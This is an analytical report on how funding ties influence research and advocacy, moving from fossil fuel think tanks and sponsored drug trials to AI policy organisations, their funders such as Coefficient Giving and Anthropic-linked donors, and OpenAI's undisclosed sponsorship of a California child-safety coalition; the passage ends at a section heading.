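The three findings are linked because the shares must add up to 100%, so a think tank that devotes more of its claims to attacking scientists must devote less to something else. With 14 observations, one or two unusual organisations can also skew the result. Coan and colleagues single out the Heartland Institute, a prominent opponent of climate policy, as heavily dependent on the ten donors.

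The study is also a poor test of ExxonMobil's influence. The company's foundation is only one of the ten donors, and most of the others are conservative foundations with no product to sell. DonorsTrust and its partner Donors Capital Fund together had the most connections in the network. Both keep their contributors anonymous, so a company could have given through them without appearing in the data.

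### University energy centres

Almond and colleagues compared 26 organisations that should have more in common, since all were academic centres that study energy. They used VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative by looking up its words in a list, to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, which promotes it. Centres that depended less on such funding wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas.

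One of the centres classed as fossil-funded was Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Bordoff and Heal (2025) challenged the findings in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*. Jason Bordoff works at the centre and has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the main objection, which is that VADER scores the mood of the whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. It rated "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" as strongly positive, at 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1.

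Bordoff and Heal then examined the 1,556 passages about natural gas that the study had taken from the centre's reports. About a third were fragments such as table headings and page numbers, and VADER had rated almost 80% of these as positive. They also used ChatGPT to assess each passage's stance on gas.

| Rating of the 1,556 passages | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
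| Negative | 16% | 11% |

This is good evidence that the study exaggerated how favourable the Columbia centre was to gas. But Bordoff and Heal rescored only their own centre, so their result does not show that the difference between centres is an error. If VADER inflates every centre's scores by a similar amount, the difference could remain. Testing this would require rescoring all 26 centres.

Their more serious objection is that the study compares centres that work on different subjects. The Columbia centre writes about gas pipelines, markets and Russian exports, while many of the centres with less industry funding work mainly on climate and sustainability. A report on European energy security will discuss gas differently from one on methane leaks, regardless of who funded them. In *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), a shorter version sent to the journal, they add that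 some of the study's results do not fit its thesis. The centres with less fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about oil than the fossil-funded centres did, and more favourably about gas than about wind.

Almond and colleagues found that reports and tweets by fossil-funded centres were more positive when they mentioned companies that funded the centre. This comparison partly avoids the problem of different subjects. But a tweet that thanks a sponsor or announces a sponsor's talk would also count as positive, so the result may be evidence of courtesy to sponsors more than of slanted analysis.

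### Drug and device trials

The best comparisons come from medicine. Most reports of clinical trials declare who funded them, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough for researchers to combine their results, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out. In 2017, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pooled such comparisons from 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

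Trials sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independently funded trials found that a product worked, for example, about 64% of sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first result and low for the second. The four available papers on side effects were too imprecise to show whether sponsored trials differed from others in what they reported.

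The reviewers found no difference between industry trials and others in most of the usual signs of weak methods, such as how trials assigned patients to treatments. Industry trials were better at keeping participants unaware of which treatment they had received. A reader who checked only for these flaws would miss the funding effect. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, and her colleagues list other ways a sponsor can affect a trial, including the choice of question, the analysis, the selective reporting of good results and the "spin" in the conclusions.

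Studies do not always find this effect. In surgery, five of 11 studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. The degree of industry involvement may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of trials that also had other funders.

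Even in medicine, nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias in the research.

An auditor also cannot apply the figure of 1.27 to think tanks. Drug companies often run the trials themselves, and a trial has a defined outcome, such as whether patients recover, which a paper on AI regulation usually lacks. The most relevant finding for policy work may be that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored trials, since many readers of a policy paper see only its summary. Only six papers support that finding, so it is less secure than the main result.

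Research on fossil fuel funding is scarce by comparison. Scientists reviewed about 14,000 articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding and found only seven that discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*.

### Whether the money explains the difference

Farrell sometimes describes his findings as if they showed that funding changed what organisations said. He told Shelton that corporate funding had "aligned their messages" over time. But in a passage that Philanthropy Daily quotes, he concedes that his correlations "cannot untangle with certainty all of the microlevel causal processes".

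The main obstacle is that he recorded whether a group had received money at any time from 1993 to 2013, not when it first did. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a group began praising carbon dioxide before or after ExxonMobil first paid it.

Farrell found no relationship between how much corporate money a group received and how central it was in the network. He suggests that a donation matters because it admits a group to a circle of influence. But ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations may equally have picked groups that were already well connected. Farrell himself told the *Monitor* that the money goes to central groups because "they are better organized and better connected". Coan and colleagues also describe money as going to organisations that specialise in attacking climate science, which implies that the organisations specialised before they were funded.

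The donors' choice of groups alone is a harder explanation to support for the change in themes after 2007, because the funded and unfunded groups stayed the same while their writing diverged. Something affected the funded groups more than the others. It may have been the money, but well-connected groups might also have picked up a new argument from each other, such as the claim many opponents of climate policy were making at the time that global warming had paused.

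A better test would compare each group's writing before and after its first grant with that of similar groups that received none. It could also examine what happened when the money stopped, as it did for some groups after ExxonMobil promised to end their funding. Bertrand and colleagues came closer to this in their study of comments on federal rules because they knew the year of each gift. For a single organisation, letters such as those between Atlas and ExxonMobil can be better evidence than statistics.

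### Industrial selection

A company can change a debate by funding people who already hold convenient views or use convenient methods, without telling them what to conclude. This is called industrial selection. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that it can distort a field even if every researcher in it is honest.

Suppose 20 researchers study whether a proposed safety rule for AI is worth its cost. Ten think it is and ten think it is not, and each publishes two papers a year. A developer that opposes the rule gives unconditional grants to five of the ten opponents. Those five hire assistants and now publish six papers a year each.

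| Researchers | Papers a year before the grants | Papers a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten who favour the rule | 20 | 20 |
| Five opponents with grants | 10 | 30 |
| Five opponents without grants | 10 | 10 |
| Share of papers opposing the rule | 50% | 67% |

A congressional aide who counts papers will now think that experts oppose the rule by two to one, although they are still evenly divided.

Opinion in the field may also shift later. Suppose three researchers on each side retire and universities fill the six posts in proportion to the papers each side publishes. Four of the newcomers will be opponents and two will be supporters, so the field will have 11 opponents and nine supporters even though nobody has changed their mind.

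All of the funded papers oppose the rule, compared with a third of the unfunded ones, so an auditor who compared them would find a large funding effect. This would not show that the developer had bought anyone's opinion, since no researcher's conclusions changed after the grant. But the money was not harmless, because it shifted the balance of what was published. An auditor who checked only whether each researcher's conclusions had changed would miss that shift.

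Tobacco companies practised this kind of selection. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares tobacco companies with technology companies, reports that the industry's Council for Tobacco Research refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have the same intentions, because they lack internal files like the tobacco companies'. George Landrith described a milder form of selection when he explained ExxonMobil's grants to Frontiers of Freedom.

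A funder can also select researchers by the methods they use. Many experiments on social media ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that these experiments may miss harms such as depression or polarisation, which could take years to build up and would not disappear in weeks. A company that funded only researchers who prefer such experiments could get reassuring results even if none of those researchers were biased in its favour.

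Statistical standards matter in a similar way. In one internal study, Meta accepted a result as evidence that its platform improved well-being if the p-value, the probability of seeing so large an effect by chance, was below 0.1. A study of the 2020 election by Meta and outside researchers used a stricter test. It found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, but treated the result as not significant because the corrected p-value was 0.076, which would have met the looser standard. Correction is good practice when researchers test many outcomes, so the stricter study was not at fault, but readers who see both studies could form too favourable a view of the platform's effects.

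A comparison of conclusions would miss some funded work. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. The findings may be sound, but they draw attention away from sugar. An auditor who looked only at what funded researchers wrote about soft drinks would overlook this research.

### Judging an argument on its merits

Many people object to scrutinising an organisation's funding at all. A bad motive does not make an argument false, and philosophers consider it a fallacy to reject a claim because of who makes it. Philanthropy Daily's reviewer says that critics of climate sceptics would be more persuasive if they examined the sceptics' ideas instead of engaging in "endless theorizing about hidden manipulation".

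The objection is right about claims that readers can check for themselves. Bordoff and Heal have an interest in defending Columbia's centre, but that doesn't affect whether VADER misreads their test sentence, which anyone can check by running the program. Readers can also check a mathematical proof, or a cost estimate published with all its data and assumptions.

Most policy work is hard for its readers to check. A legislator's aide cannot rebuild an economic model in an afternoon or find out which studies an author left out. Almond and colleagues make this point about energy centres, whose reports feature in congressional hearings although most have not been peer reviewed. These readers have to rely partly on the source, and who funded the work is relevant to how far they should trust it. Philanthropy Daily's reviewer also considers the source at the end of the article, questioning Farrell's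 study because the scholar who edited it for the journal is a democratic socialist.

Industrial selection is another problem for the objection. In the example of the 20 researchers, each paper might be sound on its own. The distortion comes from how many papers each side can afford to publish, so readers can't detect it by examining a single paper, however carefully.

How much a reader should discount an organisation's conclusion depends on how likely the organisation was to publish it even if it were wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule would cost more than it saves. An independent analyst has an 80% chance of reporting this if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. After reading such a report, the reader should raise the estimate to 80%. Now suppose an opponent of the rule chooses which analysts to fund, so that the chance of such a report is 90% if the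 claim is true and 60% if it is false. The reader should then raise the estimate only to 60%. If the report would have appeared either way, the estimate should stay at 50%.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between discounting a report and dismissing it. Even a report that was certain to appear whatever the truth is not evidence against its conclusion. It makes little difference whether the funder changed the author's mind or chose an author who already agreed, because in both cases a reader who does not know about the payment will give the report too much weight.

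AI developers already apply this reasoning to their critics. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Oracle, a rival software company, had funded it. Readers can reasonably question research that Google funds for the same reason. They should also question research funded by philanthropies that want stricter rules, because a foundation that funds only researchers who already fear catastrophic AI risks will shift the balance of published work just as a developer would.

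## Independence and what counts as a tie to an AI developer

Many organisations that work on AI policy describe themselves as independent. The word has at least three meanings:

- Financial independence: the organisation takes no money from a company with an interest in its conclusions.
- Editorial independence: the organisation may take such money, but the company has no say over what it studies or publishes.
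- Practical independence: the organisation would publish the same conclusions even if doing so cost it the funder.

An organisation can meet one of these standards and fail another. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. But it depends on them for access to their models and for "significant free tokens", which let it use the models without charge. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter article, points out that no law obliges companies to let METR test a model before release, so METR could lose that access if its findings are harsh. METR is therefore financially independent, but its practical independence is less certain.

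Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch's *Funders* page lists the projects. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". Outsiders can't easily check the answer, because changes a client requests privately leave no public trace.

Epoch depends far more on one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, than on any AI developer. Coefficient Giving provided 96% of the approximately $50 million in donations since June 2022 that Epoch lists on its page. These figures omit contract fees, small gifts and one grant with no amount listed.

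Savings can protect an organisation for a while. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 by drawing down its assets. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). An organisation without savings might have closed or changed its work to suit another funder.

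### Kinds of tie, from direct to indirect

A funding tie is a transfer of money or something worth money. Friendships and shared opinions don't count, although they may lead to a transfer.

A grant is the most direct tie, because the developer pays and gets no product in return. OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, some of it through two journalism nonprofits, according to Tofel's *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). Tofel, who has consulted for both nonprofits, advises newsrooms that build AI tools with such money to name the AI company as well as the intermediary. A think tank that received such a grant would have the same tie.

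Anthropic plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, as Pollard reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the company's November 2026 stock market debut, those shares would be worth $75 billion. An auditor should count the fund's grants as ties to Anthropic, even if the fund has its own board and staff, because its money would come from the company.

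A developer that pays for contract work gets something in return. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, which makes the fee less like a gift. But an organisation that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the client. Epoch names its clients but doesn't disclose what they pay, so a reader can't work out what share of its income comes from developers.

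Free computing or model access is worth money even though the developer gives no cash. An auditor could estimate the value of METR's free tokens from what other customers pay. Access to an unreleased model has no public price, and only its developer can provide it. Philanthropies can cover ordinary computing costs, as Coefficient did when it gave Epoch $600,000 in July 2026. Such a grant reduces Epoch's need for help from developers but makes it more dependent on Coefficient.

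Companies also pay membership fees to trade associations and some policy organisations. A small fee may come with a seat on a committee that chooses what to study. If a trade association pays for a paper, all its members have helped to pay for it. A paper funded by the Data Center Coalition, for example, would have a tie to both OpenAI and Anthropic, even if neither company knew about the paper.

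A company can also provide staff. Anthropic is spending $150 million on a fellowship that places coaches with nonprofits to help them use AI, according to Gamboa's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). A policy organisation that took a coach would receive free labour and might come to rely on Anthropic's products. The conflict of interest would be more serious if a developer paid the salary of a fellow who wrote about AI regulation. The host organisation's accounts might not show that salary, so an auditor would have to ask who pays each fellow.

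Some ties belong to an author rather than the organisation. An author who works for a developer or owns its shares may lose money if a new rule hurts the company, and people who leave often keep their shares. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR and a former OpenAI employee, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or perceived conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed an agreement not to disparage the company, though she now understands that it is unlikely to be enforceable. Such an agreement could restrict what someone publishes as much as a funding tie could.

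Some organisations also own shares. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, arguing that any gains will let it do more if AI becomes very important. Its savings therefore grow when the industry does well, whoever its donors are.

The least direct ties come through people whose wealth depends on a developer. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market debut. Many of its 5,300 employees will also have shares to give. Pollard reports that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. The matching gift is a direct tie because it comes from the company, so an organisation that refuses corporate money but accepts gifts from employees could still receive corporate money.

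These gifts also complicate Anthropic's definition of independence. Its safety policy recommends that a developer's safety claims be reviewed by outside bodies with no financial interest in the developer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, expects employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do such reviews. A reviewer could then own no Anthropic shares but depend on donations from people who do.

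Organisations have set different rules for gifts from employees of AI labs. METR was once open to them, except from senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to Barnes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. It now refuses all gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, as does the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters at news outlets and publishes Transformer. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on such gifts.

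Tofel worries much less about individual donors than about companies, because there will be many individual donors with different motives. This argument is weaker if the donors have a lot in common. Many Anthropic employees share a view of AI's risks, and they may rely on the same few advisers to choose recipients.

The same test applies to opponents of regulation. A think tank that took money from Marc Andreessen or Ben Horowitz would have an indirect tie to the AI companies in their firm's portfolio.

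These categories are broad enough to cover much of the field. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research finding that most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Labelling them all as "tied" would be of little use to readers. An auditor needs the amount, date, purpose and share of budget to distinguish a small prize received ten years ago from a current salary.

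### Measuring an indirect tie

Suppose a think tank has a budget of $4 million and gets half of it from a fund. One donor, whose wealth is mostly in an AI developer's shares, supplies 30% of the fund's money. The think tank's exposure to that donor is 30% of 50%, which is 15% of its budget, or $600,000.

The figure of 15% assumes that the fund mixes all its money together and would spread any loss evenly over its grants. The think tank could lose more or less than that:

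| What happens | Think tank's loss | Share of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| The donor leaves and the fund cuts every grant by 30% | $600,000 | 15% |
| The donor leaves, but had given only for malaria prevention | $0 | 0% |
| The donor leaves, and had paid for the think tank's whole grant | $2 million | 50% |
| The donor stays, but persuades the fund to end the grant | $2 million | 50% |

A donor who supplies 15% of the budget may therefore have power over half of it. The fund can also end the grant for reasons of its own. How much this affects the think tank's work depends on whether its staff know about the donor, when the grant is due for renewal and how easily they could replace the money, none of which the percentage measures. A grant that makes up 15% of the whole budget might also pay for all of the think tank's work on AI.

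The same method gives a rough estimate of how a fall in the developer's share price would affect the think tank. Suppose 60% of the donor's wealth is in those shares and they lose half their value, leaving the donor 30% poorer. If the donor gives 30% less and the fund spreads the cut evenly, the think tank loses $180,000, or 4.5% of its budget.

Real funds rarely publish enough for a precise answer. Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are Coefficient's main donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. Its total giving passed $1 billion that year, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. The couple therefore supplied roughly 80% of the total.

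If every Coefficient grant had the same mix of donors, about three-quarters of Epoch's itemised donations would come from the couple. But Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing, so the couple's share of its AI grants may be well above 80%.

### Authors with company jobs

Seventeen researchers argued in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

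Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker might read the article very differently after learning this. A demand for more evidence can delay regulation that might affect all of these companies. Casper and colleagues also compare such demands with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt.

In October 2024, the 17 authors added a note to the article saying that several of them had affiliations beyond the universities listed, and that the article reflected only their personal views. They could also point out that 12 of them are not accused of omitting anything, and that the article called for incident reporting and a registry, which companies might not welcome. Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that any company commissioned or edited the text.

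The omission matters even if every author was sincere. The added note doesn't identify the authors or their companies, so readers can't judge how much weight to give the roles. One line naming them would have solved the problem. A list limited to AI developers could also be too narrow, since some of these companies mainly sell data or computing services to other AI businesses.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

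Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz served as a nonvoting observer on its board. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Critics argue that groups funded by Coefficient therefore can't judge Anthropic independently.

In a post on X, Bass (2026) wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass reasoned that Good Ventures, a foundation, holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares and funds organisations that fund METR. If Anthropic failed, METR's funders would have less to give.

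METR takes no money from Anthropic. The donors it names include neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, although it doesn't name all of them. The claim about the shares is also unconfirmed. According to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, but their spokesman declined to name it.

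METR does have a different indirect tie to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which it thanks for recommending grants to it. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, one of the fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR lists its donors without amounts, so a reader can't tell how important this tie is.

According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient has refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group wants to pause the development of advanced AI, which would hurt Anthropic's business. If Coefficient rejects such groups for that reason, it is practising industrial selection. But it may doubt that the group's approach works, and one refusal isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

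Stan (2026) makes a broader criticism in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, arguing that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and good evidence supports him. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from the shares when they moved them. Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which he would be unlikely to say if he wanted to raise the share price. Coefficient's predecessor was funding work on AI safety before Anthropic existed, and most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

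Coefficient's interest in AI risk therefore can't have started with the shares, and its early grants did not depend on them, though future grants might. Whichever nonprofit holds the stake will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and outsiders can't tell whether that nonprofit funds AI policy work until someone names it.

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, including rules for recommending grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but objected that nothing guaranteed it couldn't.

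The same article describes a tie that has not produced obviously favourable work. SaferAI rates AI companies on their safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on matters including its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first, which might reflect bias or weaker safety practices at its competitors. But SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain if it favours the company.

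Critics sometimes count money that has little to do with AI policy. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion pledged. The *New York Post* presented this as spending by AI "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called that account deceptive.

By the Bull Moose Project's own count, $611 million went to candidates, advocacy groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion. The $37.8 billion matches Transformer's March estimate of what Anthropic's founders had promised to give away. The founders had not named recipients, and much of the money may go to causes such as global health.

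### The "allies" of Anthropic

In September 2026, the *Washington Examiner* reported that allies of Anthropic back groups that warn of AI's possible harms (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). The concern is reasonable because several groups with the same backers can look like several independent sources, as ExxonMobil's grantees did.

But "ally" could mean an investor, a former colleague or someone who agrees with Anthropic about regulation. A grant from an investor would be an indirect tie to the company, while a grant from someone who merely agrees with it would not be a tie at all. To support the charge against a particular group, a critic needs to name who paid it, how much, and what financial interest the funder has in Anthropic.

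Briceno's *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (2026), published by Fox News, reports that TIME and The Verge did not disclose that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor was funding their AI reporters. The description fits the Tarbell Center. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient.

In an earlier Washington Examiner article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that Tarbell "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. Tarbell also says it does not choose fellows for their ideology.

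Crosson's defence doesn't address the criticism that readers weren't told about the funding. A reporter may have complete freedom and still need to tell readers who pays the salary. NBC, for example, disclosed that Tarbell paid a fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, partly funded Tarbell. Donors can also affect the news without editing any of it, because paying for more AI reporters is likely to produce more stories about AI.

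### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology for governments. In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic.

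Critics argue that governments around the world will rely on the panel's reports, so its members should be free of such conflicts. An expert who depends on a donor may hesitate to recommend anything that would reduce the value of the donor's investments.

A defender could reply that a few philanthropies fund much of the research on AI risks, so if the UN excluded everyone who had taken their money, it might lose many of the people who know the subject best. The panel also reports by consensus, so a few members can't impose their views on the rest. But consensus can let a small minority weaken a conclusion it dislikes, so the number of members with ties doesn't fully measure their influence.

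The two sides may also mean different things by independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that scientists on such bodies need freedom from political influence. A panel could be free of government pressure while some of its members depended on a donor with shares in Anthropic.

Each alleged tie has two links to check, one between the expert and the donor and one between the donor and the company. Someone who "financed" a company may have invested in it or donated to it. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but his early support for OpenAI was a donation. A donation does not give the donor shares, so someone who only donated to OpenAI would not profit from its success.

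A conclusion that suits developers also does not prove that funding influenced it. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the panel's preliminary report for defining AI in a way that plays down the people who design it. That definition could help companies avoid blame. But Salvaggio attributes the wording to an apparent attempt to be neutral and finds a similar drift in policy definitions of AI since 2019.

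## Hidden funding in AI policy: the documented cases

METR and Epoch AI publish lists of their funders, so critics can argue about what those ties mean. In a few other cases, people helped with a project without knowing that an AI developer was paying for it. Funding counts as hidden here if readers could not learn of it from the organisation's work or website, even if a government database lists it, because most readers have no reason to look there.

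Secrecy can leave legislators and the public unaware of who paid for an argument they hear. Advocacy groups may lend their names to a campaign without knowing who runs it, and researchers may work on a project without knowing who will own the results. An organisation that discloses its own funder deserves more credit than one that waits for a reporter to do it.

The cases below have one of these grades:

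- Front group: a company creates or directs a supposedly independent organisation.
- Undisclosed grant: a separate organisation takes the money and keeps quiet about it until someone else reveals it.
- Late disclosure: the organisation or the company names the tie itself, but only after other people have relied on the work or contributed to it.

An organisation that named its funder from the start gets none of these grades, however much influence the funder had.

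### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's access to AI chatbots. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, responded by filing a ballot initiative on October 22, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative to regulate*. The initiative would have barred minors from some chatbots and set damages for harm that chatbots caused. On December 5 OpenAI filed a narrower rival initiative, which would have required chatbots to tell minors that they were talking to an AI and required developers to adopt procedures to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide.

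On January 9, 2026, the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would ban advertising aimed at children, require AI companies to use technology that estimates or checks users' ages, and require independent audits of chatbots' risks to minors.

OpenAI supported the measure openly. Common Sense Media (2026) announced the agreement together with the company, and Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported it the same day. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the effort, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*. But many child-safety groups did not know that OpenAI was also behind the coalition that later asked for their support.

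The *San Francisco Standard* revealed this on April 1, 2026. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) describes the newspaper's findings in detail. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition on January 8, the day before the joint announcement. It was legally a political action committee, and OpenAI provided all of its money.

In February the coalition's representatives emailed child-safety groups about the ballot measure and described it as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it.

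By then, other advocates were attacking the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to lawmakers from two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws. They objected that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", a definition that left out emotional distress caused by chatbots. One of their leaders also warned that a weak law would be hard to strengthen, because changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature. After Common Sense Media met opponents in February, the sponsors put the measure on hold and began negotiating with the legislature instead.

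In March the coalition's public affairs firms instead asked groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", and the new request left out the small print about OpenAI. The firms may have dropped it because they were no longer seeking support for a ballot measure. The *Standard* described the principles as vague but fairly uncontroversial, which may be why some groups signed without asking who was paying.

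| Date in 2026 | Event | Where OpenAI's name appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce the measure | In the announcement and the press |
| January 22 | OpenAI signs a state form about the committee | In the committee's registered name |
| February | The coalition emails groups about the ballot measure | In small print on an attached flyer |
| March | The coalition asks groups to endorse its principles | Nowhere in the body of the emails |
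| March 17 | The coalition launches publicly with 14 listed members | Not on the homepage or the page about members |
| April 1 | The *San Francisco Standard* publishes its report | Throughout the article |

Two of the 14 listed organisations resigned after they learned of OpenAI's role. A third heard of it only when the *Standard* called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out in time and declined to join. Another nonprofit leader told the *Standard* that the emails were "pretty misleading", but stopped short of calling them lies.

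The emails may also have exaggerated the coalition's political support. They listed several state Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those members told the *Standard* that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know which groups were in the coalition.

### What California's records contained

OpenAI's sponsorship was on record with the state before the February emails. California requires certain companies involved in political campaigns to report who owns them. In OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which Ann O'Leary signed for the company on January 22, the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The coalition left those words out of the name it used in public.

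The form also shows that OpenAI Global owns 99% of the OpenAI company involved, and that OpenAI Global's members include Microsoft. Most think tanks' donor lists reveal less about the companies behind a donor. Microsoft's membership does not mean that it gave money to the coalition or knew about its emails.

The form does not include the amount OpenAI paid. The *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a list by the state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), shows OpenAI as the only contributor under the chatbot measure, with $10 million. The list covers only contributors who gave more than $10,000, so it is consistent with the *Standard*'s finding that OpenAI supplied all the money but does not prove it. It also does not show when OpenAI first reported the payment, so the partner groups could have found the sponsor's name in February, but perhaps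 not the amount.

Common Sense Media said that it wrote the measure, but the partners seem to have amended OpenAI's initiative. The regulator's records list the money under initiative 25-0036A1, and Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* gives 25-0036 as the number of a proposal that matches OpenAI's December filing. Common Sense Media may still have written the amended text.

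Few of the groups would have thought to check this, because a charity asked to endorse some principles has little reason to suspect that the sender is a political committee. It would also have to search for the committee by name. ExxonMobil's giving reports had the same weakness. One sentence in the email identifying the sender as a political committee would have been enough to inform the groups.

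### OpenAI's interests and its reply

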